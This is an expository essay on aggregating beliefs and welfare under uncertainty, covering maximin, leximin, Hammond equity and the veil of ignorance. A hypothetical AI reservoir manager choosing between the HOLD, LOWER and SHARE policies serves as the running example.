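Both people do better with the safe act whichever belief is right, and Li's criterion requires society to choose it. Society instead chooses the risky act, which is worth at least 1.73 to it. This choice satisfies all three of Alon and Gayer's axioms because the axioms hardly apply here. The certain event is the only one that both people consider possible and give the same probability, so Lottery Pareto compares only acts with the same outcome in every state. Outcomes 3 and 2 are the only pair that both people rank the same way, so the other two axioms cover only bets between those outcomes.

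An AI system may well have a finite model of the world. For example, a system that represents the coming season only as wet or dry has two states, and its stakeholders disagree about the probability of each. A developer could test this system on every comparison the axioms cover and find no violation, yet the system could still make choices that everyone considers worse under every belief. The developer could program maximin over beliefs directly, since the formula works with two states, but the three axioms alone would not be enough to justify using it.

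Li notes that his example lacks an event that everyone considers as likely as not, which Alon and Gayer assume exists. Adding a fair coin that both people trust would expose the problem. Both prefer outcome 3 to a coin toss between outcomes 1 and 4. The toss is worth 1.00 to the first person and 0.28 to the second, but society values it at 2.31 and prefers it to outcome 3, which violates Lottery Pareto. A system with a finite model can therefore recover much of the missing structure by including a random draw in that model, as long as its stakeholders accept the odds and agree that the draw is independent of the weather.

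*Robust Social Decisions* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2016) also uses finitely many states, but allows outcomes to be lotteries. It applies the Pareto principle only when everyone has the same tastes over the outcomes of the acts being compared. This again gives a weighted sum of utilities and keeps society's beliefs within the hull, without assuming that society uses maxmin.

### Where the caution comes from

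Alon and Gayer's first two axioms allow a planner who isn't cautious and uses the average belief of 0.4. Social ambiguity avoidance rules out this planner. Society must prefer every draw with an agreed chance above 0.2 to a bet on a wet season, so it can value that bet at no more than 0.2. By the same reasoning, it can value a bet on a dry season at no more than 0.4. The two values therefore add up to at most 0.6, but under a single belief they would have to add up to 1.

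Likelihood Pareto prevents society from valuing either bet any lower, because everyone gives a wet season a probability of at least 0.2 and a dry one at least 0.4. Together, the two axioms therefore fix the value of any bet at the lowest probability anyone gives it. Assuming maxmin expected utility extends this treatment to acts with many outcomes, such as HOLD. The theorem's caution comes from social ambiguity avoidance, which is already a cautious assumption, so anyone who doubts that society should value a bet by its least favourable probability also has a reason to doubt that axiom.

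Danan and colleagues treat caution separately. In the first step of their model, society ranks two acts only if their order is the same under every belief in its set. With equal weights and the whole hull, this step eliminates SHARE, whose total of 100 is below LOWER's 120 under every belief. It does not rank HOLD against LOWER, because HOLD does better under some beliefs in the hull and LOWER does better under others.

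To choose between them, society has to complete the ranking. Danan and colleagues show that any consistent way of doing so, subject to a mild continuity condition, amounts to valuing an act by

α × (its lowest expected utility) + (1 − α) × (its highest expected utility),

where α is between 0 and 1 and may differ from act to act. For HOLD the value is 110α + 150(1 − α), which is more than LOWER's 120 whenever α is below 0.75. Two planners can therefore have the same weights and the same set of beliefs and still choose differently. Maxmin is the case where α is always 1. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) likewise treats maxmin as a second step, which completes a ranking based on unanimity across the group's beliefs.

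Society can take everyone's beliefs seriously without setting α to 1 or using the whole hull. In an example from Danan and colleagues, the French government puts the chance of 4°C of global warming under some policy at 10 to 50 percent, and the British government puts it at 40 to 60 percent. The paper's restricted Pareto principle lets the European Commission use any range between 10 and 60 percent. Kurata and Nakamura's principle about withheld judgments, restricted to cases where wants don't conflict, sets a minimum. For every pair of estimates, one from each government's range, the Commission's range must include one of the two or a value between them. A range of 40 to 50 percent is enough. When each party has a single belief, as the town and the farmers do, one value between 0.2 and 0.6 is enough. The principle prevents society from ignoring any combination of beliefs, but it lets society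 settle on an average, which social ambiguity avoidance forbids.

Mudekereza derives a different rule for a planner who suspects that everyone's beliefs are distorted. The planner guards against this by also considering other beliefs, with a penalty that grows with their distance from the plausible ones. This planner can use any part of the hull but ends up selecting one person's belief. Mudekereza explains that a planner who combines beliefs gets a different combination for each policy, which makes the result very sensitive to the policies' outcomes. A desire for robustness alone therefore doesn't justify judging each act by its own worst belief.

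A group can also act as if it were ambiguity averse when none of its members is. *Ambiguity-Averse Aggregation under Heterogeneous Beliefs* (Norman, 2025) shows that a single ambiguity-averse agent can represent a market of expected-utility maximizers with different beliefs, in cases where a single expected-utility maximizer could do so only if the economy's fundamentals were changed. This is a convenient way to describe a market, but it doesn't give a planner a reason to be cautious on people's behalf.

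### Why one dissenter should be enough

The strongest argument for listening to one person against 999 is that the planner doesn't know who is right, and a headcount may be poor evidence. If the 999 all read the same forecast, their agreement is little better evidence than one opinion. The dissenter may also have seen something the others missed.

But the axiom also applies when the dissenter has weaker evidence. If 999 people had each measured the snow that feeds the reservoir and the dissenter had guessed, society would still have to prefer the draw. An individual who uses maxmin expected utility can leave out a far-fetched belief, but a society that accepts social ambiguity avoidance must include every belief its members hold. If one person were certain that the season would be dry, society would have to prefer a draw with a one-in-a-million chance of winning to a bet on a wet season.

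Alon and Gayer reply, according to Li, that caution matters when a planner makes influential decisions, especially irreversible ones. This has some force for the reservoir. If HOLD leads to a flood that destroys part of the town, nobody can correct the mistake next season, and the system would have caused the damage by dismissing a forecast that turned out to be right. Losing a bet on the grant does no comparable harm, yet the axiom constrains both kinds of bet equally. The formula reflects whether an outcome is reversible only to the extent that the utilities already do.

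Both acts can also risk irreversible harm. If LOWER left the farmers' orchards to die, for example, the argument for avoiding irreversible decisions wouldn't settle which permanent loss to risk. Maximin over beliefs would still select an act, but the weights and probabilities would determine which one.

The appeal to irreversibility fits better with a degree of caution that varies with the act, which Danan and colleagues' formula allows. A system could set α at 1 for acts that might do permanent damage and lower it for the rest, but this can rank a worse act above a better one. Suppose HOLD, with expected totals from 110 to 150, gets an α of 1, and another act that is five points worse under every belief gets an α of 0. HOLD is then worth 110 and the worse act 145. Danan and colleagues avoid such reversals by requiring that an act that does at least as well as another under every belief never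 receive a lower value.

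## Maximin and leximin over people

Alon and Gayer's axioms do not determine the weights on people, and no fixed weights lead the reservoir system to choose SHARE. A planner who wants to prioritize the worst-off group needs different axioms. Welfare economists worked these out in the 1970s, mostly for outcomes that are certain. Their results carry over to uncertain acts if each person's welfare is defined as the welfare that person expects from the act, given their own beliefs.

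### The two rules

Write Uᵢ(f) for person i's expected utility from an act f. Maximin over people ranks acts by the lowest of these numbers:

f ≿ g if min over i of Uᵢ(f) ≥ min over i of Uᵢ(g).

Leximin first sorts each act's numbers from lowest to highest. Write U₍₁₎(f) for the lowest, U₍₂₎(f) for the second lowest, and so on. Then

f ≻ g if U₍ₖ₎(f) > U₍ₖ₎(g) at the first position k where the two sorted lists differ.

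If the sorted lists are identical, the acts rank equally. The name is short for "lexicographic maximin", because the rule compares lists the way a dictionary orders words. Each position in a sorted list belongs to a rank, not to a particular person. For three people, (3, 5, 3) beats (4, 2, 4), because the sorted lists are 3, 3, 5 and 2, 4, 4.

The two rules differ only when two acts give the worst-off person the same score. Suppose cheap electricity at night lets the system pump more water under SHARE, so that the farmers get 60 instead of 50 and the town still gets 50. Maximin ranks (50, 50) and (50, 60) equally, so a planner who follows it could turn down ten extra points for the farmers. Leximin ranks (50, 60) higher. It satisfies the strong Pareto principle, under which society must prefer an act that is better for someone and worse for nobody. Maximin satisfies only the weak version,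 and economists introduced leximin to fix this.

Such ties can be common. If the same household is worst off, and equally badly off, whatever the system does, maximin gives every act the same score, even when the acts affect other people differently. Leximin can break the tie by comparing outcomes for those other people, starting with the worst off among them.

### Hammond equity

Peter Hammond proved in 1976 that leximin is the only ranking of utility lists that satisfies three axioms. Two are the strong Pareto principle and anonymity of people, under which the ranking does not change when people swap positions. The third, now called Hammond equity, covers conflicts between two people when everyone else is indifferent. Suppose person i is worse off than person j under both u and v, and i does better under v while j does better under u. Then v must be at least as good as u:

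if uᵢ < vᵢ < vⱼ < uⱼ and nobody else's utility changes, then v ≿ u.

Sen's *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics* gives a closely related derivation. In 1977, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers used Hammond's theorem to characterize leximin for a planner who can compare people's levels of welfare but not the sizes of their gains.

The reservoir example shows how the proof works for two people. LOWER gives the farmers 40 and the town 80. We can compare it with an imaginary act that gives the farmers 48 and the town 49. The farmers are worse off than the town under both acts but do better under the imaginary one, so by Hammond equity the imaginary act is at least as good as LOWER. SHARE gives both groups 50, which is more than either gets under the imaginary act, so by strong Pareto SHARE is better than the imaginary act. SHARE therefore ranks above LOWER.

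The same steps rank SHARE above HOLD, which gives the town 38 and the farmers 84. Comparing LOWER with HOLD also requires anonymity, because the farmers are the worse-off group under LOWER and the town is the worse-off group under HOLD. By anonymity, HOLD is as good as an act that gives the farmers 38 and the town 84. By Hammond equity, an act that gives the farmers 39 and the town 79 is at least as good as that. LOWER is better still for both groups, so it ranks above HOLD. The full ranking, from best to worst, is SHARE, LOWER, HOLD.

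The general case works the same way. Take two acts with sorted utilities (a, b) and (c, d), where a is greater than c. If b is at least as large as d, strong Pareto is enough to rank the first act higher. If b is smaller than d, Hammond equity always makes some imaginary act just below (a, b) at least as good as (c, d). If a and c are equal, strong Pareto makes the act with the higher second number better. If both numbers match, anonymity makes the acts equally good.

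### The price of priority

Hammond equity takes no account of how much each person gains or loses. The planner therefore only has to know who is worse off, but even a tiny gain to that person can justify a huge loss to someone who remains better off.

Suppose one act gives one household below the dam a utility of 10 and a thousand others 90 each, while a second act gives the one household 11 and the others 12 each. Leximin selects the second act, although total utility falls from 90,010 to 12,011. The axioms lead to this result step by step. Hammond equity allows raising the worst-off household by 0.0009 while lowering one of the others from 90 to 11.5. After a thousand such steps, the worst-off household has 10.9 and the others have 11.5 each. The second act gives every household more than that, so strong Pareto ranks it higher.

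So a planner can't accept the axiom for conflicts between two people and reject what it implies for a thousand. More generally, Hammond (1979), in *Equity in Two Person Situations*, proves that if society chooses equitably whenever all but two people are indifferent, it chooses equitably in the same sense for any number of people. The proof allows people's welfare to take any form and assumes that irrelevant alternatives don't affect the choice. Leximin is one sense of "equitable" that the result covers.

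Sakamoto (2024), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, re-examines this problem under the name "tyranny of non-aggregation". Adding utilities leads to the opposite problem, the tyranny of aggregation, where enough tiny gains to well-off people can outweigh a terrible loss to the worst off. Sakamoto sets out rankings that satisfy both a principle of aggregation and one of non-aggregation.

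A weaker version of Hammond equity applies only when the worse-off person gains at least as much as the better-off person loses. Leximin satisfies it, but so do adding utilities and many rules in between. This version doesn't decide between LOWER and SHARE, because the farmers gain 10 from moving to SHARE and the town loses 30. To get SHARE from the axioms, the planner has to accept Hammond equity even when the loss is larger than the gain.

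### Jumps and the missing utility function

Leximin is discontinuous, so a very small change in utilities can reverse its ranking. Suppose one act gives the town 50 and the farmers 60 in either season. A second act gives the farmers 90 in either season, and gives the town 51 if it is wet and 48.5 if it is dry. If the town assigns probability 0.6 to a wet season, it expects exactly 50 from both acts, and leximin selects the second because it gives the farmers 30 more. If the town lowers that probability to 0.59, it expects 49.975 from the second act, so leximin selects the first, which gives the farmers 30 less and the town only 0.025 more in expectation.

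Maximin also selects the first act at 0.59, but it gives the acts scores of 50 and 49.975, so the planner can see that the choice is close. Leximin has no such scores when utilities can take any value on a continuous scale. For each possible level a of the worst-off person, leximin ranks (a, a + 2) above (a, a + 1), so any scoring function would have to leave a gap between their scores. Leximin also ranks both lists for a higher a above both lists for a lower a, so the gaps for different levels could not overlap. Every gap contains a fraction, so each level would need a fraction of its own. But there are more possible levels than fractions, because fractions can be numbered one by one and the points on a continuous scale cannot.

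Scores do exist if utilities are whole numbers. The planner can value an act at

−(q^(−U₁) + q^(−U₂) + … + q^(−Uₙ)),

where q is any number larger than the number of people. With two groups and q = 3, each point that a group loses triples its penalty, so a loss at the bottom outweighs any gain higher up.

A system with noisy estimates might treat small differences as ties, but its choices can then form a cycle. If it counts any difference of less than one point as a tie, then among the sorted lists (50, 60), (49.2, 70) and (48.4, 80), the second beats the first, the third beats the second, and the first beats the third. Rounding every utility to the nearest whole number before comparing prevents the cycle, but the cut-offs are arbitrary. For example, 49.6 and 50.4 count as equal, but 50.4 and 50.6 do not.

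### Finding the leximin choice

When there are only a few acts, a system can sort each act's utilities and compare the sorted lists. It needs another method when there are too many acts to list, such as when it can divide water in any proportions.

Suppose three users share 12 units of water, each unit is worth one point of utility, and one user's pipe can carry only 2 units. The system first finds the highest possible minimum, which is 2. It then looks for anyone who cannot rise above that level without pushing someone else below it. Only the user with the narrow pipe meets this condition, so the system fixes that user at 2 and raises the minimum for the other two, who get 5 each. Maximin would also have accepted (2, 2, 8), since its minimum is 2 as well. For n people, this procedure takes at most n rounds.

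The procedure relies on blending options. If the only options are (1, 3) and (3, 1), the highest minimum is 1, but either person could have 3 without the other falling below 1, so there is nobody whose utility the procedure can fix at 1. A method that also works when options can't be blended maximizes the lowest utility, then the sum of the two lowest without reducing the first result, then the sum of the three lowest, and so on.

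Eden Hartman, Yonatan Aumann, Avinatan Hassidim and Erel Segal-Halevi presented a different approach at the AI conference AAAI in 2025. Hartman explains in AIhub's *Interview with Eden Hartman* (2025) that maximizing total utility is often easier than maximizing the lowest utility, and that leximin is typically harder still. Their method uses any program that finds the outcome with the highest total utility to find a leximin-optimal lottery over outcomes. It requires nonnegative utilities, and its running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem. It also works with programs that find only approximate answers.

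The reservoir example illustrates how a program that only adds utilities can find a fair lottery. If we multiply the town's expected utilities by 0.512 and the farmers' by 0.488, the totals are about 60.5 for HOLD, 60.5 for LOWER and 50 for SHARE. No lottery over the three acts can give both groups more than 60.5, because its weighted total would then exceed every act's total. A lottery that selects HOLD with probability 0.465 and LOWER with probability 0.535 gives each group that amount.

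A lottery between HOLD and LOWER therefore gives both groups more than SHARE, the leximin choice among the three acts. This fits Hartman's claim that results like theirs challenge the idea that fairness must always reduce efficiency. But the lottery is fair only before the draw. If the draw selects HOLD, the town expects 38, and if it selects LOWER, the farmers expect 40. A planner who applied leximin again at that point would want to switch to SHARE, so the system has to be able to commit to the result.

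### Relative maximin and relative leximin

In *Collective decisions under uncertainty*, Kurata and Nakamura (2025) study rules of this kind for people whose beliefs differ. Their rules use 0–1 normalization, which rescales each person's utility so that the worst available outcome counts 0 and the best counts 1. They do not require one person's original utilities to be comparable with another's. The normalization is a convention for comparing people, and it can change which act wins.

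The planner then calculates each person's expected utility using that person's own belief. It takes the weighted sum of these utilities under each set of weights it is willing to consider, and values the act at the lowest sum. Kurata and Nakamura call this a relative fair aggregation rule. If the planner considers only one set of weights, the rule is relative utilitarianism. If it considers every possible set, the rule becomes maximin, as in Hayashi and Lombardi's formula, and is called relative maximin.

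In this example, the first two columns of numbers are normalized expected utilities, and the others show the value of each act under three collections of weights.

| Act | First person | Second person | Equal weights only | Each weight from 0.4 to 0.6 | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 1.00 | **0.600** | 0.520 | 0.200 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.575 | **0.550** | 0.450 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 | **0.500** |

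The middle collection leads to B, which is neither the utilitarian nor the maximin choice. A planner can therefore give the worst off some priority without making it absolute.

All these rules satisfy the Pareto principle, and under each of them, adding an outcome that is nobody's new best or worst does not change the ranking of the old acts. They also satisfy belief irrelevance, which means that people's beliefs do not affect the ranking of outcomes that are certain. The rules differ mainly in how they treat mixtures.

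If society considers the outcomes (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally good for two people, tossing a fair coin between them gives each person an expected utility of 0.5. A planner who maximizes expected utility has to be indifferent between the toss and either outcome, but many people find the toss fairer, as the economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967. Kurata and Nakamura's axiom of weak preference for mixing requires only that such a toss never rank below both outcomes, and it applies to events that everyone thinks have a 50% chance. Adding utilities and maximin both satisfy the axiom, but a planner who gave extra weight to whoever was doing best would violate it.

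Strong preference for mixing extends the requirement to any event, including one whose probability people dispute. Suppose the first person gives a wet season a probability of 0.1 and the second gives it 0.9, and an act delivers (1, 0) if the season is wet and (0, 1) if it is dry. Each person's expected utility is 0.1. A planner who adds expected utilities gets 0.2 and ranks the act below both outcomes, each of which has a total of 1, which the strong axiom forbids. Maximin satisfies the axiom because it values the act at 0.1 and each outcome at 0.

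This case is the reverse of the side contract between the town and the farmers, where both groups expected to win. The strong axiom is reasonable, since the act can only end in one of the two outcomes and it would be odd to consider it worse than either. But by the same reasoning, society shouldn't rank an act above everything it could lead to, and maximin over people does that with the contract, valuing it at 54 when either season leaves one group with 30. The strong axiom doesn't prevent this, because it guards only against shared pessimism.

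The strong axiom leads to maximin because beliefs can differ in any way. By varying them, one can construct an act that gives two people (0.001, 0.001) as a mixture of (1, 0) and (0, 1). Anonymity makes those two outcomes equally good, so the mixture must be at least as good as either. Almost any loss to the better-off person is then acceptable for a tiny gain to the worse-off one, as with Hammond equity. Anonymity matters because a planner who copied one person's preferences would also satisfy the strong axiom.

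The rules also differ on a version of Gilboa and Schmeidler's certainty-independence. Maximin violates it when people want different things. For example, maximin ranks (0.3, 0.3) above (0.8, 0.2), but blending each equally with an outcome worth (0, 1) gives (0.15, 0.65) and (0.4, 0.6), which reverses the ranking. Kurata and Nakamura therefore impose the condition on relative fair rules only when everyone wants the same things.

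| Rule | Weights considered | Axioms that distinguish it |
|---|---|---|
| Relative utilitarian | One set | Certainty-independence in all cases |
| Relative fair | Any closed, convex collection | Weak preference for mixing; certainty-independence where wants agree |
| Relative maximin | All | Strong preference for mixing; anonymity |
| Relative leximin | No such formula | Strong preference for mixing; anonymity; strong Pareto; separability |

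Separability means that people who are indifferent between two acts do not affect how society ranks the acts. The first three rules are continuous, but relative leximin is not. Yves Sprumont had already characterized relative leximin in 2013 for lotteries whose odds everyone agrees on, using a more complicated axiom about compromises.

Kurata and Nakamura also derive relative maximin from a form of social ambiguity avoidance. When everyone has the same wants, this axiom requires society to prefer a sure outcome to an uncertain act if even one person does. Suppose two people with the same wants expect 0.2 and 0.6 from an act because their beliefs differ. The person who expects 0.2 prefers any sure outcome worth more than that, so society can value the act at no more than 0.2. The basic axioms, including belief irrelevance, make society's ranking depend only on the numbers people expect, so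 society must treat 0.2 and 0.6 the same way when the difference comes from conflicting wants, and caution about beliefs becomes priority for the worst off. Alon and Gayer avoid this step because they do not use the full Pareto principle, which is one of those basic axioms.

The relative rules do satisfy the full principle, so they are open to the objection about spurious unanimity. Kurata and Nakamura reply with Sprumont's argument that a probability in Savage's theory is only a weight inferred from choices. Someone may give a large weight to the state where rain reaches a drought-stricken region because they consider that state important, not because they expect it. If so, overriding people's "beliefs" could mean overriding their values. The argument is weaker where people disagree about a forecast, as the town and the farmers do, because the weather will show whose estimate was closer.

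### Leximin over beliefs

Maximin over beliefs has a problem with ties too. Suppose flood barriers would add ten points to HOLD's total in either season, making it 80 if wet and 180 if dry. HOLD's expected total is then 120 under the town's belief and 160 under the farmers', while LOWER's is 120 under both. Maximin over beliefs ranks the two acts equally, although HOLD with barriers is better under one belief and no worse under the other.

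With a finite list of beliefs, leximin can break the tie. The sorted totals are (120, 160) for HOLD with barriers and (120, 120) for LOWER, so HOLD with barriers wins. This use of leximin requires no further comparison between people, because every number in the list is the same weighted total calculated under a different belief.

Leximin's second step cannot be applied to the convex hull, which Alon and Gayer's theorem requires, because the hull has no second-worst belief. If p is the probability of a wet season, HOLD with barriers has an expected total of 180 − 100p. The lowest total in the hull is 120, at p = 0.6. The total is 121 at p = 0.59 and 120.1 at p = 0.599, and another belief always comes closer to 120.

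A planner could apply leximin only to the beliefs that people hold, but moderate opinions would then matter in an odd way. For example, HOLD with barriers ties with an act whose total is 200 if the season is wet and 100 if it is dry, because both have sorted totals of (120, 160) under the town's and the farmers' beliefs. If a third person joins and puts the chance of a wet season at 0.3, the new totals are 150 for HOLD with barriers and 130 for the other act, so HOLD with barriers wins. If the newcomer puts it at 0.5, the totals are 130 and 150, so the other act wins. Neither opinion changes the convex hull of the beliefs, so neither would affect maximin over beliefs.

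Using only the corners of the hull, here 0.2 and 0.6, removes the influence of moderate opinions. With three or more states, though, a person's belief that shifts from just inside the hull to just outside it becomes a new corner and can suddenly decide a tie. A simpler repair is to break ties in maximin over beliefs by choosing the act that does at least as well under every belief in the hull and better under some. This selects HOLD with barriers over LOWER without needing a second-worst belief. It leaves other ties unbroken, including the one between HOLD with barriers and the act that does better in a wet season.

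## Whether caution about probabilities supports priority for the worst off

Alon and Gayer's axioms make a planner cautious about beliefs but give no priority to the worst off. That priority comes from the axioms for leximin, which involve no caution about beliefs. A famous argument for maximin seems to connect the two, because it starts with someone who doesn't know the relevant probabilities and ends with a rule that protects whoever has least.

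### The veil of ignorance

The argument is based on how a rational person would arrange a society without knowing which member of it they will be. Harsanyi used this device in 1953, and Rawls named it the veil of ignorance in 1971. Someone behind the veil could be anybody, so they have no reason to favour any one person.

Harsanyi and Rawls both asked which arrangement a person would choose without knowing their own position in it, but they reached different conclusions. Harsanyi thought that someone with no reason to expect one position more than another should consider them all equally likely. Among n people, each position then has a chance of 1/n, and the expected utility of an arrangement is the average utility of its members. Rawls replied that probabilities need a basis in evidence, which the veil of ignorance takes away. He thought that a person with no probabilities and so much at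 stake should choose the arrangement whose worst position is best.

One formula covers both views. Let αᵢ be the chance of being person i, let A be the set of chances that the observer behind the veil considers, and let Uᵢ(f) be person i's expected utility from act f. Then

V(f) = min over α in A of [α₁U₁(f) + α₂U₂(f) + … + αₙUₙ(f)].

If A contains only the list of equal chances, V is average utility. If A contains every possible list of chances, V is the lowest utility, as in maximin over people. The formula is maxmin expected utility with people in place of states, which is why disliking ambiguity can seem to lead directly to protecting the worst off.

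At the reservoir, the town and the farmers expect 38 and 84 respectively from HOLD, 80 and 40 from LOWER, and 50 each from SHARE. For an observer who has a chance q of being the farmers, HOLD is worth 38 + 46q, LOWER is worth 80 − 40q and SHARE is worth 50. The table shows the lowest value of each act within each of four sets of values for q.

| Chance of being the farmers | HOLD | LOWER | SHARE |
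|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 only | **61** | 60 | 50 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 51.8 | **52** | 50 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 47.2 | 48 | **50** |
| 0 to 1 | 38 | 40 | **50** |

SHARE beats LOWER only if the set includes a chance above 0.75 for the farmers, and it beats HOLD only if the set also includes one below about 0.26. An ambiguity-averse observer who considers chances from 0.3 to 0.7 still chooses LOWER. The argument for SHARE therefore works only if the observer is very cautious, and the veil alone doesn't determine how much caution is right.

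### How cautious an ignorant observer should be

Gajdos and Kandil (2006), in *The Ignorant Observer*, separate what the observer knows from how the observer reacts to it. Their observer ranks arrangements together with the available information about who they will be. Complete ignorance means that every list of chances is possible, but the observer may evaluate arrangements with a smaller set. Under two further axioms, this leads to

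V(f) = θ × (lowest utility) + (1 − θ) × (average utility),

where θ is between 0 and 1. One of the two axioms is anonymity. The other says that when two equally good arrangements share the same worst case, a blend of them is no better than either, because blending them provides no hedge. Harsanyi's rule has θ = 0 and Rawls's has θ = 1.

Gajdos and Kandil normalize utilities to a 0–1 scale, but the formula also works with the comparable utilities in the reservoir case. HOLD ranks first when θ is below 1/3, LOWER when θ is between 1/3 and 1/2, and SHARE when θ is above 1/2. Setting θ to 1/2 is the same as letting the farmers' chance range from 0.25 to 0.75.

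Neither θ = 0 nor θ = 1 follows from ignorance. With θ = 0, the observer must be neutral towards uncertainty, unlike Ellsberg's subjects, and must consider utilities of (½, ½) no better than (1, 0) or (0, 1), although they are more equal. With θ = 1, the observer must consider being the worst-off person for certain at least as good as not knowing who they will be. That is hard to believe of anyone, since not knowing leaves some hope of a better position.

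Rawls had two more reasons for maximin: the choice is very important because it also binds the chooser's descendants, and each party behind the veil has a veto because all of them must agree. Gajdos and Kandil answer that the first reason depends on the importance of the decision, which is separate from ignorance. The second might show what people would agree to in a negotiation, but not what a single impartial observer should choose. They recommend a θ strictly between 0 and 1.

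That compromise becomes less moderate as the group grows. With a θ of 0.2 and two people, a point for the worse-off person counts 1.5 times as much as a point for the other. With a thousand people, the worst-off person has a weight of 0.2008 and each other person has 0.0008, so a point for the worst off counts 251 times as much as a point for anyone else.

### Aversion to ambiguity behind the veil

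In *Ambiguity Aversion behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Stefánsson (2019) assumes that the observer has some idea of the probabilities but doesn't know them precisely. He adopts the philosopher Lara Buchak's premise that someone choosing for people whose attitudes to risk are unknown should be as cautious as a reasonable person could be. Because many apparently reasonable people avoid ambiguous bets, Stefánsson concludes that the observer should avoid them too.

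His argument leads to a form of egalitarianism, but not to maximin. Suppose heads wins $10, and someone can bet on a fair coin or on a coin that has either two heads or two tails. If they consider two heads and two tails equally likely, they should be equally confident of winning with either coin. If they care only about whether they get the $10, they should be indifferent. To prefer the fair coin, they have to care about the chances themselves. They might, for example, mind losing less if they had a real chance of winning.

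Behind the veil, the chance of occupying a position is the share of people who occupy it. Someone who cares about chances therefore cares about how welfare is distributed, and the value of one person's life at a given level of welfare depends on how others fare. Stefánsson's rule adds up these values for everyone, so it doesn't give the worst off absolute priority. It also conflicts with standard utilitarianism and with prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the lower the recipient's level of welfare, regardless of how others fare. On both views, the chances don't matter once the outcome is known.

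Stefánsson acknowledges that his result could count against the veil of ignorance. He, Harsanyi, Rawls and Buchak reach four different rules by making different assumptions about what the observer knows and how the observer treats risk, so the veil may be too sensitive to those assumptions to settle the matter. He also sets aside people's own conflicting beliefs, except where a belief directly affects someone's welfare, for instance by upsetting them. His argument therefore doesn't determine whose forecast the reservoir system should use.

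### An argument for neutrality

Bradley (2022), in *Impartial Evaluation under Ambiguity*, argues that an impartial planner shouldn't be averse to ambiguity at all, or at least has to give up something plausible to be so. He begins with three conditions:

- Within a state, it doesn't matter who gets which level of welfare.
- If one act's outcome is at least as good as another's in every state, the act is at least as good.
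- If an act is at least as good for everyone and better for someone, it is better overall, provided that the two acts don't differ in equality. This proviso holds if the outcomes in each state are reshuffles of each other, or if everyone always gets the same.

Ellsberg's urns show how these conditions lead to neutrality. Urn A holds an even mix of black and red balls, and urn B holds an unknown mix. In one arrangement, the first person wins if the ball drawn from urn A is black, and the second wins if it is red. The other arrangement uses urn B instead. If a bet on urn A were better for each person because the odds are known, the third condition would make the arrangement with urn A better overall. But whatever balls are drawn, each arrangement produces one winner and one loser, so the first two conditions make the arrangements equally good. Because of this contradiction, a bet on urn A can't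 be better for either person. Bradley extends the argument to show that the planner must also be neutral between the urns.

The two kinds of maximin break different conditions. In the earlier urn example, where winning is worth 100, each person's bet is worth 50 on urn A and 30 on urn B under the belief least favorable to that bet. Maximin over people, applied to these values, prefers urn A, which breaks the second condition. Maximin over beliefs first adds the two people's utilities, which total 100 in every state with either urn, so it is indifferent between the urns and breaks the third condition.

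Bradley reports that in 2018 Tom Rowe and Alexander Voorhoeve defended sensitivity to ambiguity, both in individuals' prospects and in the distribution of welfare. They objected to the usual Pareto principle because it ignores how individual prospects can combine to remove uncertainty. In the urn case, each of the two people is unsure of winning, but the planner knows that exactly one of them will win. This gives the planner good reason to be indifferent, unless the uncertainty itself harms them. Bradley replies that anyone who thinks it does harm them needs to explain why the planner may disregard that harm.

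Bradley's conditions also imply that any given prospect is equally good for everyone. But people with different information will have different preferences, so he interprets "better for a person" as the planner's judgment. The planner would have to use the same forecast to judge what is better for the town and for the farmers. Bradley's framework also excludes leximin, since he assumes that small changes in welfare never cause jumps in the ranking.

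His conditions still allow strong priority for the worst off, however. A planner could score each season by the utility of the group that does worse, then take the expected score under a single belief. This gives full weight to the worse-off group in each season without any aversion to ambiguity. If the chance of a wet season is 0.4, HOLD scores 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 80 = 52, while SHARE scores 50 and LOWER scores 40.

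### Doubt about the season and doubt about identity

The central objection to the step from ambiguity to maximin over people is that doubt about whether the season will be wet is different from doubt about who one is. The AI system running the reservoir can distinguish the town from the farmers, and it won't become either of them. A better forecast might narrow the range for the probability of a wet season from 0.2–0.6 to 0.2–0.3, but no forecast could narrow the range of chances of being the farmers, because nobody is going to draw lots for that position. A 0.75 chance of being the farmers is just a welfare weight of 0.75, which someone has to defend on ethical grounds.

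A defender of the veil can answer that it is a way of making a choice impartial, not a description of real ignorance, and that a person who is cautious about one unknown should presumably be cautious about another. But assigning equal chances of being each stakeholder is impartial too, so impartiality doesn't require a wide set of beliefs. Consistency doesn't determine how wide the set should be either. In Alon and Gayer's theorem, the stakeholders' forecasts determine the set, and those forecasts contain nothing about the chance of being one stakeholder or another.

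A system may still have real doubts about the weights. For example, its utility scale for the farmers might be a rough estimate, so that one of their points could be worth anywhere from one to four of the town's. Caution about that estimate would favour SHARE over LOWER, since SHARE gives more weighted utility if each of the farmers' points is worth more than three of the town's. This argument doesn't depend on a veil of ignorance. But it protects the group whose interests the system may have undercounted, which isn't necessarily the worst-off group.

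### Separate sets for beliefs and weights

Hayashi and Lombardi (2018), in *Fair social decision under uncertainty and belief disagreements*, show how the two concerns can start out merged and then come apart. Their most general rule puts a weight λ on every combination of a person and a state:

V(f) = min over λ in Λ of Σᵢ Σₛ λ(i, s) × uᵢ(s),

where uᵢ(s) is what act f gives person i in state s. For the reservoir there are four weights, one for each group in each season. A large weight on "the town, if wet" could reflect fear of a wet season or concern for the town, and the formula doesn't distinguish between them.

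An extra condition separates the two. If the ranking of two acts that differ only in what one person gets never depends on what the others get, the planner must use the before-the-event formula, which takes each person's lowest expected utility first and then applies the least favourable welfare weights. If instead the ranking of two acts that differ in only one state never depends on what happens in the other states, the planner must use the after-the-event formula:

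min over σ of Σₛ σ(s) × [min over αₛ of Σᵢ αₛ(i) × uᵢ(s)].

Here the planner first evaluates the distribution in each state using the least favourable weights αₛ, then applies one belief σ to the whole society. The set of beliefs is now common to everyone, but the set of weights can vary by state. Imposing both conditions leaves only a weighted sum, which removes both caution about beliefs and aversion to inequality.

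In either formula, the planner can change the set of beliefs without changing the set of weights, or the reverse. The after-the-event formula gives these values for the reservoir:

| Weights in each season | Average belief only (0.4) | Every belief from 0.2 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| One half for each group | **HOLD 65**, LOWER 60, SHARE 50 | HOLD 55, **LOWER 60**, SHARE 50 |
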